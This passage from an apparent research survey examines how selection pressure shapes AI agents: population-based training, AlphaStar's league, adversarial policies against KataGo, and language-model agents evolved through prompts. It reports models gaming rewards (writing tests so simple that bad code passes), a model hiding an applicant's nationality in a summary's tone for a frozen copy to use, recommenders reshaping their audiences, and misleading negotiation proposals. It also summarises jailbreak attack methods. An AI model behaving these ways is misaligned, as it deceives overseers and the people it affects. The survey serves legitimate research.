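Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. The network learns to predict the click. Showing an article always makes that type of reader more interested in similar articles. It also changes how often readers of that type come back, depending on how much the article interests them.

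The researchers trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the audience, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without PBT. Every ten steps, PBT selected recommenders by accuracy. It copied networks but did not change any settings.

With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Their readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without PBT, those trained with it changed their audiences less at accuracies below 60% and more at accuracies above it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

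This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide. The researchers built the drift into the model, and it also occurred without PBT, so the experiment measures only how much PBT added. Accuracy is also hard to use as a basis for comparison, because an audience with fewer types of reader is easier to predict, so the drift may be partly a cause of the accuracy. The results did hold for a range of settings, provided the audience was evenly mixed at the start and readers' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

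Retraining alone can also change what people choose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases, with no competing population. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but with most of the recommenders tested, purchases overall became concentrated on fewer items. To attribute a change in a real audience to selection, one would first have to account for effects like these.

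### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before PBT compares the learners.

With context swapping, an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma loses 1/2, and the next agent to arrive gains 1. This raises a competitor's fitness, so selection works against cooperation, much as it worked against cleaning the river when Wang and colleagues grouped their agents at random. Context swapping returned behavior in both unit tests almost to the level of learners without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning,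 there was no longer any run in which agents cooperated in most steps.

These results also make it unlikely that the cooperation was a side effect of copying or of changes in the learning rate. Copying, mutation and selection all continued, but most of the cooperation disappeared when an agent no longer received the benefits of its own earlier moves.

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when the researchers combined it with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the audience started out the same but diverged, so each swap gave a recommender readers with different interests. Context swapping would be even harder to use on a real news site, which can't copy its readers.

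### How much foresight this is

This study concerns the horizon, one of the four properties that the word "coherent" can cover. In the soccer experiment, selection lengthened some horizons by changing the discount factors that agents inherited. Here the discount factor stayed at 0 and the rewards didn't change, yet agents came to behave as if they valued the next step. A developer who checked only the stated objective would have expected the opposite behavior.

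But an agent whose whole policy is one probability can't represent the future, let alone plan for it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on short-sighted AI, warns that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. The agents in these games did no thinking, short-sighted or otherwise. Selection kept a habit whose benefits arrived later, as it does when a plant evolves to store starch for the winter. The study also provides no evidence about single-mindedness, because the agents had no second consideration to override.

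It is uncertain how strong the effect would be in larger systems. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, describes a developer who has 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, then keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. But Carlsmith argues that such outer rounds of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the gradient updates within them. The unit tests were unusually favorable to selection because they used up to 1,000 agents, ran selection rounds as often as every step, and had only one or two numbers to change.

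The question matters in practice because some researchers want to make AI systems short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. When the rewards were the same but each step got no credit for later ones, the model wrote better tests and better programs.

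Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning itself. A developer who trained many such models and kept copying those with the best final results could bring the incentive back, as PBT did in the unit tests, although the paper's experiments did not include a competing population. The incentive did return in another way in a task where a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them. When the overseer's judgment was replaced with the result that a frozen copy of the model obtained from each summary, the model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy used the hint to make its decision.

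## Self-play leagues: AlphaStar and the weaknesses that champions keep

The money-pump argument depends on somebody finding and exploiting an agent's weaknesses. In self-play, an agent always has an opponent of about its own strength, because it trains against versions of itself. If competition removes exploitable weaknesses anywhere, it should do so in programs that have played millions of games this way.

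### Games with no best strategy

Self-play can go wrong in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose an agent mostly plays rock. Training against copies of itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before, so each round looks like progress, but the agent ends up where it started. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes this as forgetting, because the agent loses the ability to beat earlier versions as it learns to beat its latest one.

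One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the third trains against half rock and half paper. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, paper averages 1/2 against this mixture, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so the third version also plays paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only when paper makes up more than two thirds of the past versions. Each run of versions that play the same move is longer than the last, and the mixture of past versions approaches equal parts rock, paper and scissors. This mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat it on average.

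A cycle of this kind is in who beats whom, not in any agent's preferences, since every version still prefers winning to losing. But it complicates the claim that competition favors the best agents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent's fitness depends entirely on who else is in the population, so selection can go on forever without producing a better player.

### Three kinds of agent

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. As in rock-paper-scissors, many strategies beat one rival strategy and lose to another.

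Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II. They first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players, then used reinforcement learning to train twelve copies of it for 44 days in a league. They regularly saved frozen copies of these agents to serve as opponents, and by the end the league had almost 900 saved copies.

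| Role | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 (one per race) | Current main agents and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it rarely wins | After each saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after each saved copy |

An exploiter saves a copy once it beats all its targets in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. It can use a strategy that would lose to almost any other opponent, such as an all-out early attack, as long as the main agents can't counter it. The saved copy stays in the league, so the main agents have to learn a defense. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player improve by targeting that player's weak points.

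The final main agents reached Grandmaster, the top rank of the official online ladder, for all three races, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Unlike population-based training, the league doesn't copy strong agents' weights into weak ones. It also keeps every saved player. Selection works mainly through the choice of opponents, which determines how much each past strategy affects what the agents learn next.

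### How the league picks opponents

When agent A trains against past players, the league picks opponent B with probability

f(chance that A beats B) / the sum of f(chance that A beats C) over all candidates C

where the standard choice of f is

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

An opponent that A always beats has a weight of zero, so A is never matched against it. The exponent p determines how strongly the league favors hard opponents.

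Suppose an agent has 100 past players to face. It wins 95% of its games against 99 of them, but only 10% against the last, an exploiter with a surprise attack. Its average win rate is 94%, so an observer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the weakness. The share of games it plays against the exploiter depends on the rule:

| Rule | Share of games against the exploiter |
|---|---|
| All opponents equally likely | 1% |
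| p = 1 | 15% |
| p = 2 | 77% |
| p = 3 | 98% |

For p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.9² = 0.81, and the other 99 players together have 99 × 0.05² = 0.25. If the agent improves until it wins 80% of games against the exploiter, the exploiter's share drops from 77% to 14%. The rule therefore keeps training focused on the agent's worst matchup, which its average win rate may hide.

Hard opponents are useless for practice if the agent never beats them. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league instead weights opponents by f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent. This weight is largest for an even match, at 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 for an opponent that the agent beats in 1% of games.

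Ordinary competition has no such matchmaker. A trading program with one serious weakness may trade for years before it encounters anyone who can exploit it, and until then its average result determines whether it survives.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of the league mattered in shorter experiments on one map with only Protoss players. They rated the main agents on the Elo scale, which converts match results into a single number for each player. The rating was 1540 with main agents alone, 1693 with main exploiters added, and 1824 with league exploiters added as well. Under the paper's formula, the 284-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means that the better player wins about three games in four.

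AlphaStar's developers also compared whole leagues by their relative population performance. This is a league's expected result when it and an opposing league each send one player to a match without knowing the other's choice, and each picks its player at random in the best possible proportions. It was 6% for the league of main agents, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Part of this increase is automatic, because the exploiters belong to the league and give it more strategies to choose from. The Elo ratings are better evidence that the main agents themselves improved.

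Another comparison used main agents only and changed how they chose opponents.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half current self, half weighted past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play produced strong agents quickly, but each typically lost most of its games against at least one predecessor. So an agent can have a high rating and again have a weakness that it once overcame.

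In the full league, main agents usually beat all older main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players, requiring a win rate of at least 70% at each step. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This is partly because most saved players were exploiters. Even so, if each main agent contributed about 86 saved copies, as a later study estimated, roughly one in 40 of the 118 million possible trios that include an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 of the 2.8 million trios made up only of main agents.

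The main agents also kept improving against 17 separately trained opponents, each of which followed a particular human strategy. This is fairly good evidence that the league removed many weaknesses, but it is less clear whether it removed nearly all of them. AlphaStar played on the online ladder under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it and prepare a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, said that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

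### The goal was fixed

Every agent in the final league received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Exploiters and main agents differed in whom they had to beat, but all of them were trained to win. Rewards weren't discounted, so an eventual win counted in full even at the start of the game. The agents' horizon was therefore the whole game, compared with about seven seconds for the Capture the Flag agents. Because AlphaStar's designers chose both the horizon and the goal in advance, we can't learn from the league whether competition lengthens horizons or favors agents with a single goal.

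The main agents did have some additional rewards. In part of their training, they earned a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game, measured by how closely their buildings and units matched those of the human player. All agents also paid a penalty when their choices strayed too far from those of the imitation network. In the shorter experiments, these additions made a great difference:

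| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from it | 1400 |
| The same, with bonuses for following human strategies | 1540 |

Agents that learned from competition alone played worse than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent, which has a rating of 418. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are harder to improve than others. An agent that only tries to win soon abandons the harder ones, which then look even weaker because it no longer practices them.

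This resembles the earlier experiments in which a thirst penalty or a novelty bonus helped agents with limited abilities. Agents with extra rewards became better at winning than agents rewarded only for winning. But the AlphaStar designers chose the extra rewards and kept them throughout, so nobody knows whether selection would have preserved them.

An earlier version of the league came closer to testing this. DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* post (January 2019) describes a 14-day league in which new competitors branched off from existing ones and inherited their skills. Each had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and also build more of a certain unit.

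The post reports that risky early attacks were common at first and later gave way to strategies such as training extra workers to build a stronger economy. It doesn't report which objectives spread, or whether agents with a preference for some unit did better than those without one. Even if it did, a preference for certain units is a preference about how to win, so the results wouldn't show what happens to an agent that values something that gets in the way of winning.

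### A league on a smaller budget

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce AlphaStar at Tencent. They trained only Zerg players on one map, and their league processed experience at about one fiftieth of AlphaStar's speed. They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, nearly all agents had converged on building the same five types of unit. An earlier attempt with a different network ran for more than 20 days and ended with much the same units.

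Part of the problem was that AlphaStar's exploiters repeatedly restart from the imitation network and need a lot of training to catch up. On Tencent's hardware, each round of catching up would have taken more than ten days. When the researchers shortened it, the exploiters stayed too weak to find the main agent's weaknesses, and they fell further behind as it improved. The choice of race probably also mattered. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar built only four types of unit in its own games between two Zerg players.

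To restore variety, they trained six additional imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from these networks. They also let exploiters inherit from one another. An "evolutionary exploiter" begins each period as a copy of whichever past exploiter has the highest win rate against the main agent. This is selection in the full sense, and it tends to improve one line of attack without finding new ones. When the periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies entered the league in quick succession and disrupted the main agent's learning. A less strict version copies an exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games, which preserves more lines of attack.

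After 33 days, the main agent beat a highly ranked human player in four games out of five. For a time, it had also built defenses against aircraft whenever it saw an opponent wall off its base, before any aircraft or airfields had appeared. It had adapted to a strong exploiter in the league at that time, which used to build a wall and then attack from the air. Against other opponents who built walls, the defenses could be a waste of resources.

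In this project, competition alone removed most of the variety that the human data had supplied and did not create its own. An agent can only learn to resist the attacks its rivals use, so if all rivals come to play alike, a weakness they never attack can survive indefinitely.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest demonstration comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

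Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat the Go program KataGo. Each program, called an adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and faced earlier, weaker versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

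The first adversary, with 0.13% as much training as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With about 14% as much training as KataGo, this adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which can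 take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the same adversary that beats KataGo. This cycle includes a program far stronger than the best humans. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among highly skilled players.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. The attack can also beat other Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against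 ELF OpenGo, and human players have since used the attack to beat several other programs.

By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a head start of two stones in a match against KataGo in July 2026. He lost the first game badly but won the next two to take the match, Kang (2026) reports in *Ten Years after the AlphaGo Shock*. Cheon (2026) reports in *"Humanity's Representative" Shin Jin-seo Surpasses AI with Two Stones* that his win in the second game was the first by a professional against KataGo in an official game. KataGo had changed a good deal since Pelrine's games, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap of eleven stones gives some idea of how much a single weakness can be worth.

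These games are evidence against the idea that competition removes exploitable weaknesses. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against an equal opponent, in a game where every loss counts, and still had a flaw that an amateur can learn to avoid. This is probably because neither side ever used the ring attack in self-play, so it never lost a game because of the flaw. Selection likewise doesn't remove a circular preference that nobody exploits.

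KataGo's weakness, however, was a lack of skill in judging certain positions. Nothing suggests that its preferences among outcomes were inconsistent. The games are therefore relevant to the mechanism behind the money-pump argument, but they do not measure coherence.

### Three attempts at a defense

Once the weakness was known, the obvious remedy was to train against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each.

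KataGo's developer had already begun the first defense in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, in case the old design caused the weakness.

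| Defense | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (late 2023) | A trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (late 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
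| Nine rounds | The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder. The new adversary in the nine-round experiment rarely won once KataGo searched more, whereas the original adversary had still done well against extra search. But every defended program lost to some new attack, often one that needed only a small fraction of the program's own training. Most of these attacks still used rings, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. A human who understands the idea can handle all the variants about equally well, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately.

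The nine-round experiment works like a small league with one main agent and one exploiter. Each new KataGo still beat the older adversaries, and each new adversary beat the older versions of KataGo, so training did not cycle. Both sides improved steadily, but the final KataGo was still vulnerable. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the researchers could train KataGo against.

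Since the transformer lost to the same attack, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. Both teams suggest that training with a population of varied agents, as in AlphaStar's league, might help. Neither team tried this on Go or trained an adversary against AlphaStar, so we don't know how well training in a full league would protect against such attacks.

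### Leagues and self-play since 2025

Researchers still use these methods and run into the same difficulty. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against a league of strong players, its own past versions and deliberately flawed opponents, so that it learns to exploit mistakes. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) uses language models to write and revise strategies for adversarial games, and attributes the difficulty of finding strategies that work against every opponent to non-transitivity.

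Language models also play against copies of themselves. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compared ways of choosing opponents for a language-model agent and found self-play the most effective. According to the overview in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), self-play on simple games such as a three-card version of poker can improve a model's reasoning more generally. In games with hidden roles, a reward for winning does not reliably teach players to work out who is on their side, possibly because, as with AlphaStar, the reward gives the agent too little to learn from.

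The closest parallel to AlphaStar's exploiters comes from safety training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request so that the harm is harder to spot, or a harmless one so that it looks suspicious, and the defender has to respond to the result. Each can reason privately before it writes, and the other sees only the final text.

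*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained its defender in a similar contest, then tested it against three automated attacks that adapt to the target model. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, while GCG's prompts can be unreadable.

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained by the 2025 self-play method | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
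| Trained in the newer contest | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The numbers are the shares of attacks that succeeded. The newer method was designed mainly to stop readable attacks. It greatly reduced their success but did no better than the older method against GCG. As in Go, the defender improved most against the kind of attack it had practiced against.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), language models write programs that try to extract a secret password from another model, and other programs that protect the password. Within ten rounds, the researchers had defenders that none of the tested attackers could get past. But those attackers were a fixed set, so the result doesn't show that the defenders would resist new attacks. In Go too, resisting a fixed set of attacks was easier than resisting new ones. The password contest also did not reward usefulness, so a program that refused to say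 anything would have been a perfect defender. To prevent this, the researchers required each defender to answer innocent questions and rejected any that could not.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method of the Go attack to negotiation. The researchers froze an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, and used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to earn as much as possible against it in a game about dividing goods. After about 50 training steps, the second model began to exploit the first, partly by making misleading proposals that GPT-OSS-120B accepted. GPT-OSS-120B was using little reasoning and might have been harder to fool with more. The researchers then repeated the test against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account how an agent's actions affect what its opponent learns to do. The new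 model could not get ahead of this agent, and the best reply it found was to cooperate.

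## Language-model agents bred by selection in simulated markets

Most of the populations described so far improved because their network weights changed. A company that runs agents on somebody else's language model usually can't change the weights, but it can change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. If the company rewords and reuses the prompts that work and drops the others, it breeds agents without changing the model.

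In an experiment of this kind, all agents run on one model and differ only in their prompts. The researcher regularly deletes some agents and replaces them with copies of others, whose prompts a language model has rewritten. The changes in wording are the mutations. People can read the prompts these agents inherit, whereas network weights are much harder to interpret. But a language model tends to make certain kinds of changes when it rewrites a prompt, such as adding detail, and these can shift the whole population in one direction even without selection.

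### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred agents that sold answers to arithmetic problems. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off. The founders' prompts were 20 rewrites of a two-sentence original that told the model it worked for an arithmetic service and should submit a number.

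Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. Its replacement received a rewritten version of the prompt used by one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round.

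The average founder lost money in both markets. It answered about 37% of problems correctly, so it lost 215 units per round in the market where errors were costly. It wrote about 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units per round in the market where tokens were costly. In either market, it could expect to go bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, an agent had to answer 80% of problems correctly in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

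The researchers also ran a neutral control with no money. In every round they deleted two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
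| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market neither rewarded nor punished errors. The model multiplies five-digit numbers by writing out the steps, so an agent that writes less mostly guesses. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, so token use accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral control, which shows that it comes from the model and not from selection. Accuracy was thus a correlated trait, which selection for short answers lowered without acting on it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track similar side effects in training that does change a model's weights.

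The evolved prompts fit these results. Late prompts included "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step" where errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens cost money.

No agent in this experiment was pursuing profit. The agents' prompts never mentioned the payment rule or bankruptcy, and the agents received no feedback and kept no memory from one round to the next. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either. Yet in the final rounds of the token market, agents collected a fee for nearly worthless answers, produced as cheaply as possible, and someone who saw only those rounds might have concluded that they were greedy. Pilgrim and colleagues note the resemblance to the selfish behavior that Hendrycks predicts. The behavior is poor evidence of a motive, as it was with Ackley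 and Littman's creatures, which fled from carnivores without any inherited aversion to them.

The collapse also depended on customers who paid without checking the work. Pilgrim and colleagues expect bad agents to do worse wherever somebody checks it, and they suggest testing a market that charges for both errors and tokens.

### What rewriting does on its own

Accuracy in the neutral control, which had no selection, rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple tests). It could also have happened because Claude tends to add advice about careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt.

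Where errors were costly, selection does not explain the entire 57-point rise, because the control rose too. The final difference between them was 27 points, which is statistically significant. Token use in that market did not rise significantly more than in the control, so rewriting alone may explain the increase. Where tokens were costly, accuracy ended 57 points below the control, so selection probably had to overcome a tendency toward higher accuracy.

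The control may even overstate how much rewriting contributed to the rise in accuracy. The control's prompts were rewritten more often, because it replaced two agents per round while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses the same kind of control for computer programs, removing selection to find out where a language model's own tendencies in revising them lead.

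Family trees provide further evidence of selection. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders still had descendants in the neutral control, compared with 5.1 where errors were costly and 1.3 where tokens were costly. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, although both conditions replaced about two agents per round. Agents in the same run are therefore too closely related to count as independent evidence, and Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as one data point.

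### Inheriting behavior or sorting the founders

A population's average performance can rise even if new agents inherit nothing useful, because selection removes the worst founders. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) tested how much behavior passes from one prompt to another. Their agents negotiated over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. The twelve founding prompts ranged from hard-line to quick to concede.

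To create a new agent, the researchers gave a language model one agent's prompt and some moves by a second agent, and asked for a new prompt that took 30% of its behavior from the second. They then compared the three agents' choices in eight scripted situations, on a scale where 0 means behaving like the first agent and 1 means behaving like the second.

When the model could rewrite the prompt freely, even a request for 0% moved the new agent to 0.30, because paraphrasing changed its behavior. A request for 30% moved it only 0.10 further. The researchers got better results by keeping the first prompt intact and adding short rules drawn from the second agent's moves, which moved the new agent by 0.33.

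The researchers scored each population against a fixed panel of founders, because scores against current rivals are a poor measure of progress when everyone is improving. Over 40 generations of selection, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with free rewriting, still below the best founder's 0.77. With added rules, it reached 0.85.

Pilgrim and colleagues rewrote a single parent's prompt instead of merging two agents, which probably preserved more of the parent's behavior. Still, part of the change in their markets may have come from selection among the 20 founders.

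### The donor game

In an earlier experiment, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) bred agents that played the donor game, in which one player chooses how much of its money to give up and another receives twice that amount. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

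Giving cost the donor money, and no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. A donor could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Each donor could see what share of its money the recipient had last given away, and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that, up to three steps back.

After each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents were told in their prompt to finish with as many units as possible and that the best half would survive.

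Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shrank in all five with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. In each model's best run, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40%, and one from the tenth generation planned to open with 62%. For two GPT-4o agents from the same generations, the figures were 20% and 6%.

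In a second version, donors could also pay to destroy twice as much of a recipient's money. The option seemed to help Claude's populations, which hardly ever used it. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may have had little to do with any of these trends. Vallinder and Hughes point out that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may have revised strategies to be more generous each generation, and GPT-4o to be less so. In the best Claude run, selection favored the more generous agents in six of ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run, but chance alone could easily produce six of ten.

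A neutral control could settle the question. The researchers would pick the six survivors at random but still present their strategies to the new agents as the best of the previous generation. If Claude's donations kept growing, the cause would be the way Claude revises strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues added their own neutral control to address this objection, but it does so only for the arithmetic market.

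### Selection among ready-made attitudes

Later studies avoid biased rewriting by having agents inherit a fixed label. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Each agent inherited one of these three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. More successful agents replaced less successful ones until only one attitude was left.

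One attitude always takes over such a population, even without selection. If four of twelve agents start out aggressive, aggression takes over by chance in a third of runs, so only a rate clearly different from one third is evidence of selection. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines a similar problem in groups of language models that reach a consensus by exchanging messages. Chance largely decides which option wins in a small group, even if the models have a slight bias toward one option, but the same bias can decide the outcome in a large group.

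*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the prisoner's dilemma experiment with four newer models and three ways of asking for strategies. From an equal start, aggression won between 2% and 27% of runs, always less than expected by chance. The payoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why. Two cooperative agents earned about 3 points each per round, and two aggressive agents earned 1 each. An aggressive agent earned 1.9 against a cooperative one, because the cooperative strategies retaliated.

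Aggressive agents did better when 10% of moves flipped at random, probably because accidental betrayals set off retaliation between cooperative agents. The aggressive agents' share of wins rose from 2% to 24% with Claude's standard strategies, and it also rose for every other combination of model and prompt.

Selection favored selfishness more strongly in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. In one game, players could contribute a unit to a common fund, which the game doubled and divided equally. Players saw only how many others had contributed, so they couldn't single out those who hadn't. A contributor got back half of its unit in a group of four,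 but only about 3% in a group of 64. By the end of the simulation, 40% of users told their model to act for the collective good when groups had four players, and 11% did when groups had 64.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) models competition among agents with cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximizing objectives. The payoff maximizers took over in a coin-collecting game, while the cooperative agents succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper suggests that effective cooperative strategies are easy to program in the prisoner's dilemma but much harder in the coin game, so differences in skill may explain part of the result.

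In these studies, selfishness tends to lose when pairs of agents meet repeatedly and can retaliate, and to win in large anonymous groups. The researchers supplied the attitudes, so the studies show which ones spread under given rules but can't show whether selection would create a selfish or single-minded agent where none existed.

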